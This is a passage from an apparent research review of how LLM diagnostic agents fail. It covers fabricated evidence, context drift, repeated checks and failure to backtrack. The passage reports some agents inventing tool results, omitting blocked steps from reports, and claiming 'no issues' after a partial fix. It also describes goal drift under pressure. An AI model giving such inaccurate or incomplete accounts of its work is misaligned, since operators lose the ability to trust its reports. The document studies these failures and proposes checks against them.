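Riddell and colleagues conclude that skipping the calls forces a model to guess or hallucinate the routes. The comparison supports this, although the two workflows differ in more than how the model gets the map. The 23.4% figure measures tool use, not fabrication. The agent still had every alert in its prompt. In the first application, Qwen 3 4B named the faulty component about as often as when it was given the map directly, and in the second it did so more often. An agent can therefore name the right component even if it made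 up the route.

In ReAct runs, assuming a tool result was associated with about 1.5 times the usual chance of a correct diagnosis, but less than a third of the usual chance of a valid route. The association with correct diagnoses may reflect which models were running, because the Qwen models made procedural errors of this kind far more often than most of the others and were also among the most accurate. It is therefore not good evidence that assuming results helps.

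Unanswered tool calls cannot fully explain fabricated evidence, because it was most frequent in the single-pass runs, which had no tools that could fail. A failed call also does not always lead to fabrication. In 12.5% of its failed runs, Qwen 3.5 Plus gave up on a source of evidence after an error or an empty result, which leaves the diagnosis short of evidence but adds nothing false.

Cornacchia and colleagues measured how often agents made invalid tool calls, such as calls to a made-up tool named "plot_metric". Invalid calls were 4.6% of all calls in successful runs and 23.2% in failed ones. The researchers regard this as strong evidence that such calls harm the diagnosis, but difficult incidents could cause both more invalid calls and more wrong answers. The figures also don't show what the agents wrote about the data they failed to get. One could test this by making the same tool call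 fail in half of a set of otherwise identical runs and counting how often the agents invent data in each half.

A third explanation is that training rewards a guess over "unknown". Suppose a correct answer earns one point, and both a wrong answer and "unknown" earn nothing. A guess that has probability p of being right is then worth p points on average, so guessing beats abstaining however small p is. If a wrong answer costs c points, a guess is worthwhile only if

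p − c(1 − p) > 0, which means p > c / (1 + c).

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models learn to guess because training and most benchmarks reward guessing. Suppose instead that a test gives one point for a right answer, none for abstaining, and a penalty for a wrong answer. A model should then answer only if it is more than 50% sure when the penalty is one point, and only if it is more than 75% sure when the penalty is three. The argument is largely mathematical and is about language models in general.

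Diagnostic benchmarks often use scoring that rewards guessing. Riddell and colleagues count a case as solved at the top-three level if the right answer is among the three hypotheses. In one of their applications, picking three components at random would include the faulty one 30% of the time, while a blank answer would never score. This gives the agent an incentive to guess the diagnosis. Inventing evidence goes further than guessing, but an agent may be more likely to do it when it also has to justify each hypothesis, as it did here, because it has no real justification for a guess. The scoring alone doesn't show that this incentive caused the fabrications in the traces.

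The most directly tested explanation is that agents pass each other summaries without the work behind them. Kim and colleagues changed their framework so that the Executor returned its code and full output along with the summary, and received more of the Controller's reasoning. Communication errors fell in all four models tested, by about 14 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and 15 for Claude Sonnet 4. These errors include several kinds besides misattributed evidence, such as code that doesn't match the instruction, so it isn't clear how much misattributed evidence fell. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no misattributed evidence even in the original framework, where its code almost always matched the instruction. A summary alone presumably does little harm when the work behind it is what the reader assumes it is.

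Agents that share all their messages can still fail to question one another's evidence. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied debates in which several agents answered questions in medicine, finance and other fields. Once a group had agreed too early, its members were 1.87 times as likely to leave evidence unchallenged as in comparable debates. Unchallenged evidence, like a summary that has lost its source, can let a weak claim pass as established.

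A lack of domain knowledge may explain misread evidence better than any of these. Riddell and colleagues found that the rate of misread metrics varied little between models and between the two agent workflows, and they attribute these errors to insufficient knowledge of the field. Luo and colleagues make a similar claim about medicine, where an agent may obtain the decisive finding but not recognise that it contradicts the diagnosis. Neither group tested this by supplying the missing knowledge and counting the misreadings again. If they are right, an agent could still misread evidence even with working tools, a sound scoring rule and full access to the raw data.

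### Guessing and unreported obstacles in newer models

Most of these measurements come from models that are no longer current. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, publishes more recent figures on guessing from AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

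These rates count only the questions whose answers a model didn't know, so a model that knew 80% of the answers and guessed on 59% of the rest would give wrong answers to about 12% of all questions. The rates differ enough between models to suggest that guessing is avoidable. But the test measures what a model does when it doesn't know a fact, and a diagnostic agent can usually check. The figures are most relevant when it can't, for instance because node 4's metrics are unavailable. It is an open question whether a model that guesses at facts also invents readings in that situation.

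OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two of the company's tests, the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. The result does not show that the models made up the contents of the file, but an omission can mislead the reader of a diagnosis in a similar way. If the agent could not open node 4's log and omits this from its report, an operator will probably assume that the log contained nothing unusual.

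Cornacchia and colleagues observed a related omission in an actual diagnosis. A faulty configuration had set the number of running copies of a service to zero. The agent noticed, started one copy, and reported that there were no issues. The configuration was still wrong, so the fault would return the next time someone restarted the deployment.

Acknowledging missing evidence is better than hiding it, but it doesn't complete the investigation. In Song and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol often correctly reported what evidence was missing but did not always run the analysis that would have supplied it. It scored 0.09 out of 1 on complete diagnoses, against 0.28 for the best model, Qwen3.8-Max, even though the two did equally well on isolated analytical tasks. Agents earn points for locating the problem and supporting it with the right indicators, so one that stops after reporting a gap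 gets little credit.

### Matching citations to tool results

An ordinary program can catch fabricated evidence because no tool result matches it. A framework can store every tool result under an identifier and require the agent to attach an identifier and an exact quotation to each finding. The program then checks that the stored result contains the quotation. Riddell and colleagues' judge uses a looser check that accepts a close match on the component, the metric and the time. Loose matching tolerates paraphrase but may accept a reading from the wrong disk, so exact quotations are safer where the framework can require them.

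The table applies the strict check to the errors from the checkout incident.

| What the agent claims | What the program finds | What would expose the error |
|---|---|---|
| The release's log is full of timeout errors | No stored result from that log | The matching check |
| Node 4's disk metrics are normal | Only a rejected request | The matching check |
| The checkout software is at fault, because its traces contain the delay | The traces, correctly quoted | Seeing which step took the time |
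| Node 4 is healthy, because a search found no errors | A genuine empty result | Asking whether node 4 sent any data at all |
| Only updated servers are slow | The Executor's summary, correctly quoted | Reading the Executor's code |
| The cause is "invoice lock starvation" | Possibly genuine quotations | Comparing the answer with the permitted list |

The check works for the first two rows because it only has to establish whether a record exists. To catch a misreading, a program would have to judge whether the record supports the claim, which requires knowledge of the system. For example, anyone can look up the four-second write time on one of node 4's disks. But it points to a bad disk only because the node's other disks are fast, and the checker would have to do part of the diagnosis itself to see that.

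Summaries also make evidence harder to check. If the framework stores only the Executor's summary, the Controller's quotation will match it perfectly even when the summary is wrong. A checker can at least trace the claim back to the search that produced it if the framework also stores the code and raw output.

The results of two attempts at prevention are consistent with this. Luo and colleagues' framework accepts only evidence derived from a tool result, and they found no fabricated evidence among its failures. In 31% of those failures, however, it did not backtrack, partly because it did not recognise that genuine medical findings contradicted its hypothesis. Lu and colleagues' safeguards made agents much less likely to abandon a source of evidence after an error, but did not reduce misread semantics. These went from 11.8% to 13.6% of runs, a difference that was not statistically significant.

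Matching also cannot catch what the agent leaves out. To address this, a framework could list every tool call that failed or came back empty and require the final report to account for each one. An agent that never managed to open node 4's log would then have to disclose that.

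## Context drift: repeated checks and revived hypotheses

An agent can collect real evidence, read it correctly and still lose track of it, as when the agent in the checkout incident resends its database query. Everything it cites is true, so a program that matches citations to tool results would find no error. Repeating the query wastes a turn, and losing track of the result can also lead the agent back to a cause it had already ruled out.

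### Three meanings of drift

Luo and colleagues call this loss of the investigation's state "context drift". They take the term from *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025), which instead measures how far a model's behaviour departs from a reference model's as a conversation goes on.

At each turn t, both models read the same conversation and assign a probability to every possible continuation y. If q_t(y) is the probability from the model under test and p_t(y) the probability from the reference, the divergence is

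D_t = Σ_y q_t(y) log [q_t(y) / p_t(y)]

The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the tested model gives more probability to continuations that are unlikely under the reference model. Suppose there are only two possible next steps, repeating the database query and inspecting the disks. If the tested model gives each a probability of 50%, and the reference gives them 10% and 90%, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51.

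Dongre and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the reference and tested three open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which played the customers of a shop or an airline. The divergence did not keep growing. It fluctuated around a level that differed from model to model. To estimate that level, the researchers fitted the change from one turn to the next as

D_{t+1} − D_t = a + b·D_t

If b is negative, the divergence tends to return to −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B this level was 20.4, and it fell to 17.6 when the researchers restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7.

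Drift therefore doesn't have to grow without limit. But these conversations lasted only about ten turns, and noise alone can make b negative, because an unusually high reading tends to precede a lower one. The measure is also a poor guide to lost findings. An agent that resends the database query would score zero if GPT-4.1 would have resent it too. An agent that wastes one turn in ten has a steady level of drift, even though its wasted turns add up.

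Goal drift is a change of objective. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents in a simulated stock market to maximise profit, then sent them messages pressing them to cut emissions instead. GPT-4o-mini drifted, while newer models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept to the goal for 30 steps, apart from small fluctuations. Several of the newer models drifted when they took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. An agent with goal drift might stop looking for the cause of the slow checkout and start tuning the checkout's general performance, whereas an agent with context drift keeps looking for the cause but loses track of what it has found.

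### Findings that stay in the context but go unused

When an agent repeats a check, the earlier result is often still in its context. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "state drift" for cases in which the relevant fact is in the context but the agent acts on an outdated or incomplete version of it.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 306 questions about past conversations in a version of the test that puts every necessary fact in the prompt. It got 36 wrong, and LLM judges from two model families agreed that 16 of these errors (44%) were state drift. State drift was most common in failures on questions that required combining several conversations (10 of 14). Human annotators assigned the label less often than the judges did, so 44% is best taken as an upper limit. The 16 errors are about 5% of all the questions.

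Fan and colleagues then built a harder test, StateMemBench, in which facts and decisions change during a long conversation. Each question has a tempting wrong answer, usually a value that was once correct or that the conversation mentions more often. With the whole conversation in its context, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the tempting answer to 64% of 322 questions and the correct one to 15%. The cases were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't estimate how often state drift occurs in ordinary work. The results do show that drift doesn't require a very long context, because the model did no better on the shorter conversations, of about 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words), than on the longer ones.

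The same two errors are possible in a diagnosis. The agent in the checkout incident names the new release as its leading suspect in turn 2 and excludes it in turn 5. By turn 12 the context may mention the release thirty times, in change lists, server names and the agent's own reasoning, but mention its exclusion only once. An agent that gives too much weight to the early commitment or the frequent mentions will suspect the release again. This is the closest current experiments come to explaining revived hypotheses, although Fan and colleagues tested questions about research projects, shopping and personal finance, not diagnoses.

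DeepSeek-V4-Flash did not clearly do better with a reasoning trace. On 50 of the original questions, it scored 76% with one and 84% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Long and distracting contexts

A model that uses a recent finding well may use it less reliably many turns later. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested how well a model recognises something it has seen before, which an agent must do to avoid repeats. Qwen3-8B processed 400 short records one at a time, each with a code. It had to number the records and flag any code that had appeared earlier. Serval ran the task 20 times and kept the model's answers, including wrong ones, in its context.

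In runs with no earlier recognition error, the model had a 0.19% chance of making one at each step up to step 200 and a 1.1% chance at each step after that. The context never exceeded 24,401 tokens, well below the 40,960-token limit. The model did not get worse late in the run on codes that had appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, missing 7 of 120 before step 200 and 4 of 100 afterwards. The additional misses involved codes from much further back. The model missed 20 of 80 from 150 steps back and 8 of 80 from 300 steps back.

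Serval also found that false alarms increased. The model flagged one new code as a repeat in the first half of the task and 39 in the second, out of more than 3,700 new codes in each half. For a diagnostic agent, this could be worse than repeating a check, because an agent that wrongly treats node 4's disks as already examined will skip the examination that would have solved the case.

When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the model lost count in all 20 runs, though it never did so without the insertions. Giving the model a list of the codes seen so far helped it recognise old material somewhat better but also made it lose count every time. In a separate experiment, Serval changed one of the model's earlier counts by ten, and the model carried the error forward in every run. This is an example of self-conditioning, in which a model's past errors lead to new ones. The records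 are much simpler than telemetry and the model is small, so the rates won't transfer to a modern diagnostic agent. But the experiment does separate recognising old material, processing new material and keeping a running total, which a single success rate would combine.

In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four larger open models, including GLM-5.0 and Qwen3.5-397B, on questions that require many web or document searches. As the runs grew longer, the models increasingly gave up or offered wrong answers that they described as uncertain. They did this long before their contexts were full, and sometimes on questions that they could answer in other runs.

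An LLM judge also marked each step in which the agent repeated failed attempts or made no progress. Among GLM-4.7's runs of similar length, those with more such steps were generally more likely to end in surrender or an uncertain wrong answer. Asking the model to continue made almost no difference to the share of runs with these endings, which went from 58.2% to 57.8% on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web questions. Xia and colleagues conclude that the accumulated record of failure makes the model more likely to stop. That is plausible, but hard questions also produce both more failed attempts and more surrenders, and comparing runs of similar length only partly controls for difficulty.

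*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, describes an experiment in which web agents' success rates fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same tasks came after a long history. The agents failed mainly by losing track of the task and getting stuck in repetitive loops, even though the relevant information was still in the context.

### Findings lost in a summary

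*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that when a framework shortens the history, whatever it discards never reaches the model again, unless the agent retrieves it. In a diagnosis, negative results seem especially likely to be discarded. "The database is normal" looks minor next to an alarming error message, but it keeps the agent from investigating the database again.

The prompt for writing a summary may not mention causes the agent has already ruled out. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the summary prompt that Codex used, which lists progress, key decisions, constraints, next steps and critical data as the things to include. A careful model could record an excluded cause under progress or critical data, but the prompt doesn't explicitly call for it. The note that introduces the finished summary includes an instruction for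 the next model to avoid duplicating work, but this helps only if the summary records that work.

The best evidence that missing records cause repeats comes from Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*. They took 300 partly completed runs of Qwen3-8B on CodeGym, a collection of tasks that require many tool calls. For each run, they made one version of the history with the most recent completed call and its result, and one without, then sampled the model's next action eight times from each. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples when the record was present and in 48.8% when it was missing. The two versions differed only in that record, so its absence must have caused the extra repeats.

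Whole runs show the same pattern. Chen and colleagues define a loop as a call that repeats an earlier one exactly and returns the same result. Qwen3-8B looped at least once in 29.0% of runs with the full history. That rose to 57.3% when the framework summarised the history each time it passed 4,096 tokens, and to 64.7% with a limit of 2,048 tokens. Loops were also 2.9 times as common with summarised history for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, although that comparison includes only the summarised runs long enough to need a summary.

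Missing records do not explain all the loops. In a quarter of the summarised runs, the model repeated a call that was still in its context word for word, and the loop rate was still between 52% and 63% when the summaries listed past actions. The 29% loop rate with the full history could come from a small chance of repetition at each step. Those runs averaged about 12 steps, and a 3.3% chance of a repeat at each step would produce at least one repeat in about a third of them (1 − 0.967¹² ≈ 0.33). This calculation is rough, because the 3.3% applies to the latest call in a shortened history, but it suggests that a fairly reliable model can still loop in many of its runs.

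*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) tests how replacing an agent's history with a summary affects its next actions. The researchers restored the same state of a simulated set of apps and let the agent continue from either the raw history or the summary. With the summary, the agent's first action failed or hit an obstacle more often, by 0.108 such actions per run, or about one extra in nine runs. From the second action on, it also fetched more information that it had already obtained. The agent apparently tried to act on details it no longer had, failed, and fetched them again.

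The evidence from the strongest models is more reassuring. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested frontier agents on long, realistic tasks. For two models with million-token context windows, performance hardly changed whether the framework summarised the history at 160,000 tokens, at 380,000 or in between. Saving the full history to a file for the agent to consult did not consistently improve on an ordinary summary. But the summaries did lose information. On one benchmark, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules against cheating, and later summaries omitted more.

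These results are compatible. A limit of 4,096 tokens forces a summary every few steps, while an agent with a limit of 160,000 may finish a short diagnosis without needing one. The kind of task may also matter. A programming agent's work survives in the files it has written, so it can recover much of its progress by reading them. A diagnostic agent that rules out the database as the cause leaves no such record in the system it is investigating, so if the summary omits that finding, the agent has to repeat the measurement.

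Summaries can even improve results. In Xia and colleagues' tests, summarising by length raised GLM-4.7's accuracy on BrowseComp from 33.8% to 49.0%. The model almost stopped giving up and made more than twice as many tool calls, though 42% of its runs ended without an answer, mostly because they ran out of turns. Removing the record of failed searches seems to have kept the model searching. Removing negative results is less attractive in diagnosis, where they are often findings. A normal database measurement rules out a possible cause, while a web search that returns nothing useful may reveal little about the answer.

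### Unshared histories and narrow habits

When two agents divide the work, one may repeat an instruction because it was never told what happened the first time. Kim and colleagues explain the OpenRCA agent's repetitions this way, since its Controller receives only the Executor's summary. If the code fails because a column isn't named as expected, the Controller may request the same analysis again.

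The share of steps with such repetition differed greatly between the models.

| Model | Steps that repeat a failed approach |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 17.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 5.9% |
| Solar Pro 2 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% |

Because the step counts are unclear, these percentages are best read as a ranking. All five models worked with the same restricted summaries, but two never got into a loop, so restricted summaries don't always lead to repetition, though they may make it more likely. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have avoided loops because it had few failures to repeat, since its code almost always ran and followed the Controller's instructions. That can't explain why Solar Pro 2 avoided them, because its code departed from the instruction in 22.5% of steps.

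When Kim and colleagues let the Controller see the code and its full output, the average run fell from 11.9 steps to 9.2. They credit specific error messages with stopping the Controller from repeating failed instructions. Fewer misunderstandings between the two agents would also have shortened the runs, so the drop isn't due to less repetition alone.

An agent can also repeat itself because it uses only a few kinds of query. Lu and colleagues sorted each database query into one of eleven purposes, such as scanning for symptoms, following a request from service to service, or checking the resources of a named component. They then counted sequences of five queries. In the ThinkDepth.ai framework, Qwen 3.5 Plus made five request-following queries in a row 0.96 times per run. It also often alternated between reading logs and scanning for symptoms. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, such sequences occurred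 at most 0.12 times per run. Qwen's runs were longer, at about 45 rounds against 31, but that difference is far too small to explain an eightfold gap.

The two models differed most in what they did after the opening survey. Sonnet checked the resources of a named component in 82.8% of its runs, and Qwen in 16.6%. Sonnet also made at least partial use of the previous round's relevant evidence 54.3% of the time, compared with 24.9% for Qwen. In incidents caused by resource faults, Sonnet named the right service 94% of the time and Qwen 75%. The two were practically equal on faults in web requests, where request traces and logs are more informative.

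These sequences show a persistent preference for one kind of evidence. They are not loops in Chen and colleagues' sense, because five request-following queries may concern five different services, and each may return something new. An average of 0.96 doesn't mean that nearly every run contained such a sequence. If overlapping sequences count separately, as they usually do in this kind of analysis, ten request-following queries in a row contain six sequences of five. In the checkout incident, an agent with this habit would repeatedly follow slow orders to the invoice step without opening node 4's disk metrics. Restoring lost findings would not help, because the agent never saw those metrics.

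### When repeating a check is useful

Repetition often accompanies failure. Across the six models that Chen and colleagues compared, an average of 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, against 33.4% of runs without one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 48% and 12%. But a difficult task can cause both the loop and the failure. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to avoid loops, its loop rate fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but its success rate only rose from 25.1% to 25.9%. Looping in that model seems to have been mostly a sign that it was already stuck. Similar training raised the success rates of two larger Qwen models by about seven percentage points.

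Some successful runs also contain repeats. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts a step as repeated when an agent takes the same action in the same state for at least the third time. The agent repeated steps in 44 of 134 household tasks and still completed 14 of those 44. On a map-reading test, it completed only 3 of the 64 tasks in which it repeated steps.

An agent that returns to a service it has already checked may be diagnosing well. Lu and colleagues found that correct runs returned to services on the fault's actual path, at the same distance from the cause, more often than incorrect runs. Incorrect runs moved more often between relevant and irrelevant services. An agent may query the right service again to get a different metric or to compare with the period before the fault, so a rule against revisiting services would probably penalise some good investigations.

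Bayes' rule helps to separate useful repeats from wasteful ones. If a check returned r₁ the first time and returns r₂ the second time, the probability of a hypothesis H becomes

P(H | r₁, r₂) = P(H | r₁) × P(r₂ | H, r₁) / P(r₂ | r₁)

If the second result is certain to match the first, both probabilities in the fraction are 1 and the probability of H doesn't change. The agent can learn something from a repeat only if the result might differ. In medicine, it might differ because tests are sometimes wrong. If a test misses 20% of cases at random, two tests in a row miss only 4%, but repeating the test adds nothing if it always misses the same patients.

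A repeated check is therefore wasteful if an earlier call with the same scope returned a valid answer that the agent can still read, and a new call couldn't realistically return a different one. The table applies this test to the checkout incident.

| Repeated check | Could it tell the agent anything? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The database query from turn 3, for the same hours | No, the records for those hours are complete | Wasteful |
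| The checkout's response times, after the operator redirects the invoices | Yes, the system has changed | Needed to confirm the diagnosis |
| Node 4's disk metrics, after the first request timed out | Yes, the first request returned no data | Worth another try |
| The same request, after the tool rejected a misspelled name that the agent has not corrected | No, the tool will reject it again | Wasteful |
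| Node 4's write times for each disk, after an average for the whole node | Yes, the average may hide one slow disk | Useful |
| The database query from turn 3, after a summary dropped the answer | Yes, the agent no longer has the answer | Necessary, but avoidable with a better summary |

Published definitions include parts of this test. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), a benchmark for programming agents, counts nearly identical calls as duplicates if nothing substantial has changed between them. It exempts checks that confirm a repair, commands whose output varies over time, and intentional batches. *MEMTRACK* (2025), which tested agents on workplace tools, lets agents widen a search gradually unless the increments become very small. It reports about 20% redundancy, including cases where an agent running GPT-5 opened the same ticket in its 8th and 25th tool calls. Such repeats tended to come after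 a gap of three or more turns.

Broader definitions produce much higher figures. *CARE-PO* (2026) reports that a judge considered 61% of a small model's tool calls removable, but that figure includes calls that returned nothing relevant as well as repeats. Chen and colleagues' definition is the strictest and the easiest to automate, because a program only has to compare calls and results. It sensibly excludes repeated calls that return something new, which made up about 30% of Qwen3-8B's repeated calls before its training. But it would miss repeats in which an agent asks the same question in a slightly different form.

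Similarly, an agent is right to revive an excluded hypothesis if it has since learned something that weakens the reason for excluding it. Suppose the agent discovers in turn 8 that the monitoring tool leaves out database requests that never finished. The five-millisecond average from turn 3 then covers only completed requests, so the database is a possible cause again. If the agent returns to the database without such a discovery, it has probably lost the turn 3 result or given it too little weight.

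To apply this rule, the agent needs the reason for the exclusion as well as the verdict. If a summary keeps "database ruled out" but drops the measurement behind it, the agent can't tell that the discovery in turn 8 matters. It may then fail to put the database back on the list.

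## Failure to backtrack: keeping a hypothesis that the evidence has refuted

An agent that fails to backtrack keeps a refuted hypothesis even though the refutation is still in its context, and it sometimes describes that refutation correctly. This differs from context drift, in which an agent may revive a refuted hypothesis because it has lost the refutation.

### The steps of backtracking

To backtrack, an agent has to notice that a finding conflicts with its hypothesis, lower its confidence in the hypothesis, withdraw whatever depended on it, and return to an alternative. It can fail at any of these steps. In turn 5 of the checkout incident, the agent finds that slow saves come from both old and new servers, which a faulty release would not cause. It stops treating the release as the likely cause, drops the idea that the release changed how the shop saves invoices, and turns to the disk.

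An agent can't notice that a result conflicts with its hypothesis if it never uses the result. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) describes a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify an unknown compound. It requested a list of possible molecules with the right formula and received 20 candidates, including the correct one. It then guessed one structure after another without consulting the list.

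An agent can notice a problem with its evidence without becoming less confident in its conclusion. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-V4-Pro concluded, from data it had generated itself, that no model could exceed 85% accuracy on one task. It raised the right objection, that its data might be harder than real data, but dismissed it with arguments that didn't address it. Accuracy had reached 100% on an earlier version of its data. The conclusion it kept was negative ("hypothesis refuted"), so agents can hold on to negative conclusions as well as positive ones.

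An agent may also admit that a hypothesis was wrong but keep the conclusions it drew from that hypothesis. In the checkout incident, it might rule out the release as the cause and still assume that the shop now saves invoices in a new way. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) describes this pattern in dialogue, where models acknowledge a correction and then give an answer influenced by the old interpretation.

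Finally, an agent may keep a refuted hypothesis because it has no alternative. In another chemistry run from Ríos-García and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 suspected an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. The simulation showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measurement showed three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", proposed no other molecule, and submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, reasoning that simulations can have errors. Simulation error does not explain the mismatch well, because a simulation may put a signal in slightly the wrong place, but the six hydrogens follow directly from the molecule's structure.

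An agent that finds an alternative hypothesis can still fail to reach a specific diagnosis. When Luo and colleagues tested their own framework on the osteomyelitis case, it accepted the negative MRI and dropped the infection hypothesis in favor of an autoimmune disease of the blood vessels. It then chose poor tests until its budget ran out, and could name only a broad category of disease. This was still better than the confident misdiagnosis from the agent that invented a finding.

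### When an extra assumption is justified

Luo and colleagues illustrate failed backtracking with an agent that suspects an ankle fracture. An X-ray rules out the fracture, so the agent should next consider soft-tissue damage. Instead, it proposes an "occult micro-fracture", a rare injury that an X-ray can't detect.

Some fractures don't show on a first X-ray, and doctors find them later with an MRI or a second X-ray. So an agent isn't always wrong to keep suspecting a fracture after a negative X-ray, and a rule against doing so would make agents miss some injuries.

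The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis on its own. To predict that a fracture will show up on an X-ray, a doctor also has to assume that the break is large enough to see, the angle is right, and the image belongs to this patient. If the X-ray is clear, the doctor can conclude only that there is no fracture or that at least one of these assumptions is wrong. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes the same point about modern research, where a faulty instrument, contamination or a data-processing error can cause an apparent conflict between hypothesis and evidence.

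If auxiliary hypotheses can save any hypothesis from any result, we need a rule for which ones to accept. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Karl Popper accepted an auxiliary hypothesis only if it made the theory easier to test. Imre Lakatos, writing around 1970, looked at how a theory changes over time. He called a change progressive if it predicts new facts and some of them turn out to be true, and degenerating if it only adjusts the theory to fit results it had got wrong.

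The proposal that led to Neptune passes both tests, but a good proposal can still be false. Urbain Le Verrier, one of the astronomers who predicted Neptune, later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for decades and never found it, and Einstein's general relativity eventually explained the irregularity without an extra planet.

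This suggests that a diagnostic agent should consider an extra assumption if it has support other than the conflict it was added to resolve, or if it predicts a result that the agent can check and would not otherwise expect. An assumption that meets neither condition is ad hoc. Independent support gives the agent a reason to believe the assumption, but a new prediction is only a reason to test it.

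| Extra assumption | Independent support | New prediction the agent can check | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ankle has a fracture too small for the X-ray, though nothing else suggests a break | None | An MRI would show it | Treat it as unlikely, and order the MRI only if missing a fracture would be serious |
| The same, but the patient is very tender over the bone | The tenderness | An MRI would show it | Keep it as a possibility and consider the MRI |
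| The new release damaged node 4 without leaving a trace in any log | None | None | Drop it |
| The database measurement left out unfinished requests | The monitoring tool's manual | The database received more requests than it completed | Compare the two counts |
| The simulation gave the wrong number of hydrogens | None | It would also miscount them in known molecules | Test it on a known molecule before relying on the excuse |

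The micro-fracture is testable, so by this criterion it isn't as bad as the untraceable damage to node 4. The agent's mistake is using the fracture to defend the diagnosis. The agent should either order the test that could confirm the fracture or treat it as unlikely.

### How much a negative result leaves

Bayes' rule shows how unlikely the fracture has become. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of patients with this kind of injury have a fracture. The X-ray detects 90% of fractures (its sensitivity) and is clear in 95% of patients without one (its specificity). After a clear X-ray, the probability of a fracture is

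P(fracture | clear) = (0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.03 / 0.695 ≈ 4.3%

Out of 1,000 patients, 300 have a fracture, and the X-ray misses 30 of them. Of the 700 without a fracture, 665 have a clear X-ray. So 695 patients have a clear X-ray, and 30 of those have a fracture.

Those 30 patients already include everyone with an occult micro-fracture, because the 10% is the share of fractures that X-rays miss. The agent therefore can't raise the probability above 4.3% by pointing out that X-rays miss some fractures. If anything, "occult micro-fracture" is less probable than "fracture", because it is a more specific claim.

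Independent evidence of a fracture does raise its probability. If marked tenderness over the bone is four times as common in patients with a missed fracture as in those with none, finding it raises the odds from 30:665 to 120:665, a probability of about 15%. The result also depends on the initial probability. If 80% of such patients had a fracture, the probability after a clear X-ray would still be 30%, and an agent that then dropped the fracture hypothesis would be backtracking too soon.

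A doctor may also reasonably splint an ankle with a 4% chance of a fracture, if a missed fracture would do much more harm than an unnecessary splint. The doctor doesn't have to believe the ankle is fractured to make that decision. An agent's report should keep the diagnosis separate from the treatment decision.

The evidence against the release in the checkout incident is far stronger than a clear X-ray. Suppose the agent checked twenty slow saves, and a faulty release would slow saves on all six storage nodes equally. The probability that all twenty would be on the same node is then (1/6)¹⁹, less than one in a hundred trillion. The release can explain this pattern only with an extra assumption, such as hidden damage to node 4, so that explanation can hardly be more probable than the assumption.

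### Recognising a conflict without changing the answer

In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) tested separately whether a model notices that a new fact affects a conclusion and whether it revises the conclusion. Their program generates conversations in which a conclusion holds by default until an exception defeats it. The terms are made up so that a model can't rely on remembered facts. A conversation might state that drems normally glow and that Pim is a drem, then add that Pim belongs to an exceptional group that doesn't glow. After each new fact, they ask the model whether the conclusion holds (yes, no or unknown), and then whether the fact strengthened it, weakened it or had no effect.

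In the most informative turns, the model had accepted the conclusion and the new fact defeated it. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled the fact as weakening the conclusion in 95.4% of these turns, but gave the correct new answer in only 20.3%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%. In an ordinary diagnosis, it can be right to note that a finding weakens a hypothesis and still keep it, because it may remain the best one available. In these conversations, keeping the answer is an error because the rules determine the correct answer at every turn.

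Sadhu and colleagues measure the asymmetry as a gap:

gap = accuracy on supporting facts − accuracy on defeating facts

Both accuracies come from turns where the model had previously answered "yes". The table gives the gap for default rules like the one about Pim and for inheritance, where properties pass down a hierarchy of classes unless something blocks them.

| Model | Gap, default rules | Gap, inheritance |
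|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking mode | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.55 | 0.36 |
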